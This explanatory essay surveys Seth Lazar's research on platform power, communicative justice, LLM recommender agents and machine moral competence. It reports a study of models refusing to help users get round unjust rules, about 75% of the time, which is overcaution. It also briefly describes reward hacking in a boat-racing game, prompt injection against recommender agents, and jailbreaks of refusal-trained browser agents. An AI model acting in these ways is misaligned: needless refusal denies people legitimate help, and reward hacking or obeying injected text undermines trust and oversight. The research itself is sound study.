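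So the shoe advert is still harmless, and the structural complaint is about the system that delivers it. This part of the argument is persuasive, but Benn and Lazar give less support for their claim that automated influence has "surely" played a significant role in recent political upheaval. Small effects could swing a close vote, but that doesn't show that they have.

They conclude that fixing these problems would take a central authority, but that technology companies have no legitimate claim to that role and governments already have too much power over people.

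### Communicative justice

Lazar's second Tanner lecture, *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* (2024), looks for a way forward in public communication. It starts from the point that communication needs someone to express something and someone else to pay attention. Platforms govern both expression and attention in three ways.

Architecture is what a platform lets people do. It includes whether they must use their real names, how long a post can be, who may reply and whether private messages are encrypted.

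Amplification is how widely the platform shows a post. A recommender system filters posts down to a shortlist for each user and then ranks it. Lazar measures amplification on a scale from zero, when a post is on nobody's shortlist, to one, when it is at the top of everybody's.

Moderation is enforcing the platform's rules against people it believes have broken them. Hiding a post is moderation if the reason is that it breaks a rule, but curation if the reason is that it seems dull. The difference affects what users are owed. Someone banned for breaking a rule should be able to contest the ban, but Lazar doesn't think people need a hearing about where each of their posts ranks. He wants outsiders to be able to examine the ranking system as a whole instead.

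Theories of free speech are mostly about when the powerful should leave speakers alone. Lazar thinks platforms need other guidance as well, because they can't avoid shaping communication. He compares them to an authority that has to design the only language a community will speak, and can revise it at any time. Telling this authority not to interfere would be useless, since it needs to know what purposes the language should serve.

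Lazar's standard is communicative justice, which requires platforms to shape public communication and distribute attention in ways that serve people's interests in communicating, while respecting them as moral equals. Those interests include being heard, learning things, finding a community and being entertained. People also share an interest in what Lazar calls civic robustness, the ability of those subject to some power to find each other and hold it to account. This can matter even where democracy may be out of place. Lazar says his university isn't democratic and perhaps shouldn't be, but its students and staff still need to be able to criticise it together.

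Platforms can distribute attention unfairly because it is scarce. Posting is easy, but people can read only so much, so promoting one post leaves less room for others. Lazar draws on the political philosopher John Rawls to say what would be fair. A speaker's chance of an audience, like an applicant's chance of a job, may depend on talent and effort but should not depend on race or sex. Platforms should also serve audiences' interests as well as possible, taking special care not to give disadvantaged groups a worse service. Lazar would accept less equal chances for speakers if audiences gained a great deal from it.

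The political theorists Joshua Cohen and Archon Fung hold that a fair opportunity to speak is not a right to have others listen. Lazar thinks there is a limited right to be heard, at least at first and by some suitable audience. The comparison with jobs is strained here, because a platform that distributes attention is distributing other people's time. But Lazar needs only the weaker claim that platforms control which posts people get a chance to see, and can distribute that chance unfairly even if nobody has a duty to listen.

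His standard also covers harms that no single person causes. Imagine a man in a tank that will flood if a switch flips. A thousand people each press a button that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping it. The chance that he drowns is

1 − (1 − 1/1000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

In a second version, each button adds one litre of water and the man drowns once there are more than 700 litres. If all thousand people press, he would still have drowned had any one of them not pressed. Lazar thinks online radicalisation can resemble the first case, and a mass of "likes" on an insult can resemble the second. Because banning someone for one small contribution would be disproportionate, he recommends showing such posts to fewer people. He argues that the platform, like the tank, turns the small contributions into a serious harm.

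### The danger of public control

By Lazar's "who" test, a democratic public should decide what communicative justice requires in practice. But a government that controls platforms can bury criticism of itself, and holding governments to account is one of the main purposes of public debate. Democracies that take this power also make it easier for authoritarian states to claim it. Rules made in one place can also bind people who had no vote on them, as when companies apply European Union rules worldwide to save money.

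Lazar accepts all this, and calls states the biggest threats to communicative justice. He proposes separating the authorising of platforms from the running of them. Elected governments would set a broad mandate and stay out of daily decisions. The platform could be a public body with the independence of the BBC, or a private company that no longer makes its money from surveillance and keeping people online. Companies that failed in their duties would face massive fines.

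This reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. A government that can impose massive fines for breaching a vague mandate can pressure a platform without acting on any individual post. Much would depend on independent courts and on a mandate narrow enough for them to apply, but Lazar wants a broad one.

Lazar's argument also faces a constitutional obstacle in the United States, where it could fail in court even if it is right as philosophy. He argues that a company governing other people's communication can't dismiss regulation by calling its own rules self-expression. Platforms made that kind of self-expression argument against state content moderation laws in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). According to *First Amendment Governance*, a law review article, the Supreme Court decided the case on the requirements for challenging a law as a whole, but gave some guidance on what governments may do.

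### Can a feed weaken moral skill?

The worry in HMI's prospectus that automation might erode moral skill could also apply to news feeds. Schuster and Lazar (2024), in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, argue that paying attention well is a moral skill, which involves attending to the right things, to the right degree, in the right way and for the right reasons. Attention can matter apart from its results. For example, a babysitter who stares at her phone all evening is negligent even if the child comes to no harm.

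They compare this skill to repairing bicycles. Both have standards of success, both take practice, and both depend on the available tools. A child may stare at someone in a wheelchair until other people's reactions teach her to do better. If software chooses what we attend to, we may get less of this practice. Their argument has four main premises:

| Premise | Type | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Attending well is a moral skill that needs practice | Philosophical | Examples such as the babysitter |
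| People rely heavily on recommender systems | Empirical | Figures from 2023: the average internet user spends over six and a half hours a day online, about two and a half of them on social media |
| These systems often direct attention badly | Partly empirical | Business incentives, and research on feedback loops and moralised posts |
| Relying on automation weakens the skill | Empirical | Research on drivers, and on people who use several media at once |

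There is good evidence that people rely heavily on recommender systems, although not all time online is spent following recommendations. There is also good reason to think that these systems often misdirect attention. They learn from clicks and viewing times, which may not reflect what people care about, and posts that stir moral emotions such as outrage tend to get more engagement whether or not the emotion is warranted.

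Schuster and Lazar also warn that a system may learn to change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. They illustrate the risk with a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded an AI system for scoring points. The system learned to circle endlessly and crash into things to score, and never finished the race. The example shows how a badly chosen goal can go wrong, but not that recommender systems are manipulating people in this way.

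The fourth premise has the weakest support, so moral deskilling is a reasonable worry but not yet an established effect. People in partly self-driving cars tend to stop watching the road, and people who often use several media at once are more easily distracted, though distractible people may simply be more drawn to using several media. Neither finding is about whether someone gets worse at noticing a friend in trouble. Schuster and Lazar admit that their evidence is "indirect and correlative", and point out that platforms have not given independent researchers the access needed for better evidence. A more direct test would randomly assign people to a recommended feed or a plain one for several months, then compare how readily they notice a friend's distress, both online and offline.

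Part of the argument would hold even if the test found nothing. Suppose your feed reliably shows you posts from a depressed friend, but you would forget about her if the posts disappeared. Schuster and Lazar say you would be failing her as a friend, because your attention depends on the feed and not on your concern for her. Calendar reminders for birthdays are usually different, because people set them out of concern for their friends. Schuster and Lazar accept that people can use a feed in the same spirit, but doubt that many will keep it up on sites built to hold their attention.

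### Language model agents as recommenders

Schuster and Lazar suggest having language model agents choose content. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) develop this idea in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used…* and criticise current recommender systems for depending on mass surveillance, concentrating power in large platforms, treating behaviour as a guide to what people really want, and making it hard for people to direct their own attention.

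These faults largely come from learning about posts and users by tracking behaviour on a huge scale. A language model can read a post and ask the user what she wants, so it needs records of everyone's clicks much less. The agent would keep a record of what it had shown her and a description of her goals in ordinary language, which she could read and correct. It would search different sites, rank what it found and explain its choices. If she had asked to see posts that make her angry only if they are important, it could leave out most arguments about the culture war but include one about a coming referendum, and tell her why.

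Lazar and colleagues don't promise that this would repair public debate. They say the rigorous evidence that recommender systems cause its problems is mixed, but they think the four faults are still worth fixing.

One danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page to hijack an agent that reads it. The agent might hold a detailed profile of its user and be able to act in her name. Lazar and colleagues call the threat serious but "not clearly worse than today's status quo". That seems to understate it, since an ordinary feed can't act on anyone's behalf.

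It is also unclear whether people would put in the effort. Few users use the controls platforms already offer, and Lazar and colleagues concede there is no easy solution. If people let the agent decide everything, they will get no more practice at directing their attention than they do now.

In his lecture, Lazar is sceptical of "middleware" (recommender systems from other companies that users could plug into a platform), partly because many sensible individual choices can add up to a bad result for everyone. Personal agents seem open to the same objection. Lazar suggests that they could take collective harms into account and coordinate with each other to some degree, but someone would have to decide what they should coordinate on, which raises the question of authority again.

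### Agent advocates and platform agents

Lazar (2024) calls these systems "Attention Guardians" in *Frontier AI Ethics* and expects the major platforms to stop them from browsing their sites. He sees more hope in social media built on open protocols, which no single company controls.

The platforms could also offer agents of their own. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, favour agents that users control over agents that platforms control. For example, an online shop's agent could use what it learns about a customer's budget to sell her more, while an agent she controls could use the same knowledge to find her a better price. Lazar and colleagues expect companies to add language models to their products while continuing to surveil users, and warn that an agent handling all of someone's digital life could give a company even finer control over that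 person.

However, even when people control an agent, a company that supplies the model inside it can still decide what the agent will refuse to do. Lazar and colleagues hope that models anyone can download and falling computing costs will let people run capable agents on their own devices. That would weaken the supplier's control, though most people would still depend on a model that someone else had trained.

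An advocate can also be too loyal. On a podcast from the AI company Imbue, Lazar worried about agents that are aligned to the user's interest "and damn everybody else". If one person's agent books every free appointment at a clinic in case she needs one, it helps her but harms the other patients. Advocates therefore need limits that their users can't remove, so user control can't be complete.

### Language models in democratic decisions

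Some researchers want to use language models in democratic decision-making. A model might summarise what citizens have written, combine their opinions or predict how they would vote on questions they haven't seen. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali 2024) argues that models should be "kept well clear" of formal decisions.

They hold that some parts of the democratic process are valuable in themselves, and that we should not automate these parts. Voting is a natural example. Even if a model could predict every citizen's vote perfectly, the citizens would not have decided anything.

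The other reason is practical. Where people are unequal and disagree deeply, they need fair and transparent procedures to settle their differences. The losing side has little reason to accept a result that depends on a model's reading of public opinion if it can't check that reading. This objection could weaken if models became much easier to check.

Lazar and Manuali do want language models to help in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, organise and hold their leaders to account. For example, a model could explain a bill to someone without legal training, or help them find other people the bill affects.

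The boundary between the two spheres is hard to enforce. Suppose ten thousand people comment on a proposed law and legislators read only a model's summary. The legislators still cast the votes, but the model has influenced a formal decision by filtering what they see. Banning the summary could make things worse, because busy legislators might read only the comments from well-known organisations. One compromise would be to publish the summary before the vote, with links to the original comments, so that people could object if the model had left out their comments.

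## Moral competence and the safety of AI systems

Much AI safety research focuses on testing what a model will do and then training it to behave better. Sociotechnical AI safety also considers the people and institutions around the model. Suppose a developer trains a language model to refuse to write scam emails, and it refuses every time a tester asks. A scammer can still switch to a model without that training, or ask for innocent-looking sentences one at a time and put them together. Lazar and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this general point in a 2023 essay, "Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones". Stopping the scammer also depends on banks, email providers and the police, which tests of the model don't assess.

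### Lazar on catastrophic risk

In 2023 Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson published "AI Safety on Whose Terms?" in *Science*. They objected to letting technologists alone decide which risks count and which values a safe system should serve. In an essay the same year, Lazar, Narayanan and Jeremy Howard questioned whether avoiding extinction from AI was an urgent priority, and criticised the case for putting it ahead of preventing nearer harms. They wanted institutions that could deal with present risks and would then be better placed to handle new ones.

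Seth Lazar turned more of his attention to catastrophic AI risk in 2024. He gave a lecture called "What, if anything, should we do, now, about catastrophic AI risk?" at Purdue University and in Mainz, Hong Kong and Rio de Janeiro. When the Knight Institute (2024) appointed him as an adviser that August, he said sociotechnical work should look ahead "without becoming wholly absorbed in more distant risks". In 2025 he and Tim Dubber argued that military AI agents built for cyberattacks threaten critical infrastructure around the world. Such a catastrophe would start with armed forces deploying a weapon and would not require an AI system with plans of its own.

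MINT Lab now lists Lazar as "a Research Scientist at Resolution" as well as a professor at Johns Hopkins. Resolution is a nonprofit founded by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. Its founders want principled reasons, backed by theory, to expect that an AI system that behaves well in tests will also behave well outside them. They want these before anyone trains a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people). In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, they say superintelligence could be trained within a few years.

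Lazar's own writing does not support calling this a conversion. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, an essay for the Cosmos Institute, he still treats preventing extinction as one aim among several. He argues that even readers who care only about extinction need morally competent AI, because a system may have to choose between options that all carry some small risk of it. He also worries about people gradually losing their skills and their control over events. He does not take back his 2023 argument in the essay, and working at Resolution doesn't show that he shares its founders' timetable.

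He has clearly changed his mind about machine ethics. In 2018 and 2020 he gave talks titled "Machine Ethics: A Solution in Search of a Problem", and he recalls thinking that the technical field was mostly a waste of time. Then he tried ChatGPT on moral cases. He now ranks moral competence among the most important abilities an AI system can have, and MINT Lab plans to devote 70% of its effort to the broader ability that includes it.

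### Four things to test

That wider ability is normative competence, which Lazar defines as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons. It has an analytical part, knowing which reasons bear on a choice and what they support, and a practical part, being disposed to act accordingly. People can have either part without the other, like an ethics professor who behaves badly or a kind neighbour who can't explain why they act as they do.

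MINT Lab tests for four properties. Suppose a landlord bans pets after a tenant has moved in with her dog, and she asks a chatbot how to hide the dog during an inspection.

| Property | What it means | In the tenant's case |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Noticing what matters | The ban came after she signed the lease |
| Grounding | Connecting those features to reasons | She could not take the ban into account when she agreed to the terms |
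| Justification | Turning reasons into a conclusion | Weighing the unfairness against, say, a neighbour's allergy and the risk of eviction |
| Coherence | Making judgments that fit together | Treating an employer who changes the rules after hiring someone in a similar way |

Suppose two models both refuse to help her. The first gives only one reason, that tenants must follow their landlord's rules. The second describes the ban as unfair, but warns that she could lose the flat if she is caught and suggests she contest the ban. A test that scored only verdicts would give both models the same mark. But if the landlord banned visitors of a particular religion, and nobody risked eviction, the second model's reasons would favour helping, while the first model would still refuse.

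The lab also avoids scoring verdicts because reasonable people disagree about them, though Lazar still requires a conclusion to fall within a socially acceptable range as well as being well argued. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue by analogy that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to maths questions wouldn't be good at maths, because it would reproduce their mistakes. Many tests of moral ability, including some that use verdicts from the Reddit forum HMI studied, have the same flaw because they reward predicting people's answers. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar survey the existing tests in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), which preceded most of the lab's own experiments.

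Scoring reasoning also has a weakness, because language models can write a decent argument for almost any conclusion. Lazar's answer is to require a model's judgments to be coherent with one another. The model then can't invent a new principle for every case, so its stated reasons are a better guide to what it will do next.

### Finding what matters in a messy story

Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments on six models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. The first used 12 short moral dilemmas from published datasets. The models and 22 members of the public listed the morally relevant features of each case, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers and picked the better one on each of these five tasks.

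The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor i a strength βᵢ such that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ)).

The human answers have a fixed strength of zero. GPT-4o scored 0.33 at spotting relevant features, which means raters would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time. Four of the six models did significantly better than the humans on this task, and none did significantly worse on any task.

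Published dilemmas, however, usually leave out irrelevant details and use morally loaded words, such as "steal" where a witness would have seen someone put a jar in a bag. For the second experiment, the team therefore took unpublished stories, had GPT-4o remove morally loaded words and hide the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, and asked an expert in moral philosophy to choose the best 12. They also collected answers from professional philosophers. This time there were 586 raters.

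Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.35 at spotting relevant features, which means its answer had about a 41% chance of beating the human one. Gemini and DeepSeek also did significantly worse than the public, while the other three models were level with it. No system differed significantly from the public at giving reasons or reaching conclusions. The philosophers did no better than the public on any measure.

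Irrelevant detail may not be the only cause of the reversal, since the second experiment also had new stories, new human writers and a mostly British set of raters. In both experiments the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each case but used each model's first answer, which gave the humans an advantage. If philosophers can't beat the public at moral analysis, philosophical training may not help, or raters may not be able to tell when it has. Lazar himself later became sceptical of such ratings because length and style sway them.

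His lab has since run a larger test without raters. The researchers generated over 4,000 cases, kept 1,000, and asked models to list the morally relevant features of each. They then added irrelevant detail, a surrounding chat or other distractions, and asked again. The lists largely matched, although a very small model did very badly. Lazar, who does not name the larger models in his essay, concludes that on this test moral sensitivity "basically seems solved". The result is good evidence that distractions no longer disrupt the best models, which supersedes the main finding of 2025. It is weaker evidence that they notice the right things, because a model that missed the same fact both times would still produce matching lists.

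The lab also re-examined MoReBench, a test by researchers at New York University and the company Scale AI. Philosophers had written detailed marking criteria for 1,000 cases, and the best models' answers met about 60–70% of the criteria. Lazar and his colleagues pointed out that nobody knew how well a person would score. When they had models write criteria from the same instructions the philosophers had received, the models scored as high as 89%. Some of the philosophers' criteria were also ambiguous, and the models' original scores rose when the team removed them.

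Lazar infers that reasoning well about a single written case is "either solved or solvable". That seems fair, but the writer of a case has already decided which details to mention. The lab has labelled 190 first-person video clips to get closer to real scenes. It does not yet have human scores to compare with the models' scores, and Lazar makes no firm claim about how well the models do.

### Do the judgments fit together?

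Coherence is harder to test, because it concerns many answers at once. Lazar, Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury took 100 statements that each contain something one can vary, such as the number of people a policy would help, and made seven versions of each, from least to most worth choosing. They then had models choose between each version and 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per comparison, swapping the order half the time. If w(Aₖ) is how often version k wins against the same rival, a coherent model should give

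w(A₁) ≤ w(A₂) ≤ … ≤ w(A₇).

A model that prefers saving ten people to planting a forest should still prefer saving people when the number rises to twenty. The best models scored 70–80% on this measure. GLM 4.5 Base, which was trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant, scored 10%.

Chance may account for some of the shortfall. When a model is equally likely to choose either option, a win rate based on 20 choices has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so neighbouring versions can easily swap places. But Lazar also noticed that models were more coherent on subjects close to those their developers had probably covered in safety training. He suspects that this training gives a model a stable character only on such subjects, and that elsewhere the model draws on the mix of characters it absorbed from its original data. His lab has yet to test this. If he is right, we could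 learn little from a model's good behaviour in ordinary conversations about how it will act in strange situations, where its character matters most.

### Rules that don't deserve obedience

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) uses a large set of cases like the tenant's question to test whether models can tell a rule that deserves to be followed from one that doesn't. A rule can fail because the body behind it has no authority, its content is unjust or absurd, someone applies it unfairly, or a person has a good enough reason for an exception. The researchers paired each of these four kinds of failure, plus a control group of sound rules, with 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords and families.

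Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the cases, each a request for help in breaking a rule. Automated checks removed cases where a reasonable person might defend the rule, leaving 1,290. The team gave these to 18 configurations of models from seven families: Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1, Grok 4, Qwen 3.5, GLM 5 and Nemotron 3. GPT-5.4 then classified the answers without being told which model had written them, and two human reviewers agreed closely with its decisions on whether an answer helped.

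Models failed to help users get round bad rules in 14,650 of 19,430 responses, or 75.4%. That figure includes answers that offered sympathy or legal options but not what the user had asked for. The models did distinguish to some extent between bad and sound rules, since they helped users break sound ones only 4.2% of the time. Claude and Gemini made this distinction best. The GPT-5.4 models were the strictest, helping with about 8–11% of requests to get round bad rules. Grok 4 helped with 58% of those requests, but also with a third of the requests to break sound rules.

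An automated check flagged 57% of the bad-rule cases as needing knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, which may explain some of the refusals. But models also declined to help 59.6% of the time in the remaining cases. They often saw what was wrong with the rule, and 56.5% of the responses that declined to help discussed whether it deserved to be followed.

Pattison and colleagues define blind refusal as refusing without considering whether the rule is defensible, so a model that considers this and still refuses is not refusing blindly. It may be overriding its own judgment, as they think, or it may have decided that helping would be too risky for the user. Their classifier labelled about 70% of the unhelpful responses as mentioning some harm apart from breaking the rule. By that count, at most about 30% were blind in the strict sense, but human reviewers thought the classifier was too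 quick to detect such harms. The experiment clearly shows that models are reluctant to help people evade even plainly bad rules, but it is less certain how much of that reluctance is thoughtless.

It also isn't obvious that models should help more. If one company's model decides for millions of people which laws they may ignore, the company gains a power that would be hard to justify under Lazar's "who" test. But by his account, refusing requests is also a way of governing people. The researchers avoided the hardest part of this problem by including only obvious injustices. Developers have since replaced the tested models, so the percentages describe how models behaved in early 2026.

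### Agreement and disagreement

Someone still has to say which reasons an AI system should act on when the people it affects disagree. Sydney Levine, Matija Franklin and colleagues, including Lazar and Kilov, propose an answer based on contractualism, the view that we should act on terms that everyone affected could agree to under fair conditions. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2026) argues that because reaching such agreements takes a lot of time and resources, even for advanced AI, a system should approximate them. It should use shortcuts when little is at stake and think harder when the extra effort is worth it.

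The agent that could book every free appointment at a clinic in case its user needs one can't get all the patients to negotiate. It can follow a simple rule of one appointment each, because patients would probably accept it. If its user needs two linked appointments for a single procedure, the rule fits badly, so the agent should work out what the other patients would say if it asked them. Most would presumably agree, since they might need the same favour. If the second appointment would delay someone's urgent treatment, the agent should ask the clinic rather than guess.

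Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov are more pessimistic in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025). They examine three ways of giving AI systems values: collecting moral judgments from a crowd, training on people's ratings of answers, and training on a written constitution. When a system makes a morally controversial decision, people who disagree need a good reason to accept it. The reason could be grounds to think the system is more likely to be right than they are, or a political reason to go along with it anyway, as people do after losing a fair vote. Schuster and Kilov argue that none of the three methods provides either kind of reason.

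Contractualists can reply that their view doesn't require agreement about morality as a whole. Patients with opposed religions can agree on how to run a waiting list, and most of what an agent does is closer to that than to deciding when life begins. But, as with predicted votes, a model's prediction that people would accept something doesn't mean they have accepted it. Somebody must also decide who counts as a party to the imagined agreement and what happens if there is none, and those choices can be as controversial as the original question. The two papers fit together best if agents use imagined agreements for everyday frictions and leave deep disagreements to real institutions. Agents would then also need moral competence to tell which kind of case they were facing.

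Lazar takes a similar view of superintelligence. He would treat it like a powerful state, limiting what it may do and requiring justifications that the people under it could not reasonably reject. He prefers this to trying to build a "loving machine god" that acts on the moral truth, because that should terrify anyone with a different idea of that truth.

### Knowing and doing

In almost all of these experiments, researchers ask a model a moral question and study the answer. An agent carrying out a task usually isn't asked one. For example, an agent told to tidy a shared folder has to notice for itself that one file contains a colleague's medical records. MINT Lab calls this the gap between knowing and doing, and names it as the next frontier for its research.

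There are reasons to expect a gap between analytical and practical moral competence. Kilov and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained to refuse harmful requests were easy to jailbreak when operating a web browser. Lazar says that people who want to behave better don't usually start with a PhD in moral philosophy. He suspects that nothing fundamental stops analytical competence from becoming practical competence, but calls his focus on the analytical kind a bet that could turn out wrong.

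The lab has two plans for closing the gap. One is to build moral sensitivity into agents one domain at a time, starting with privacy, which would help with the medical records. The other is to put many agents into simulations where they cooperate only with agents that are coherent. This would at least test what agents do instead of what they write about ethics. But cooperation isn't always good for outsiders. Shopping agents, for example, could keep all their promises to each other while agreeing to fix prices.
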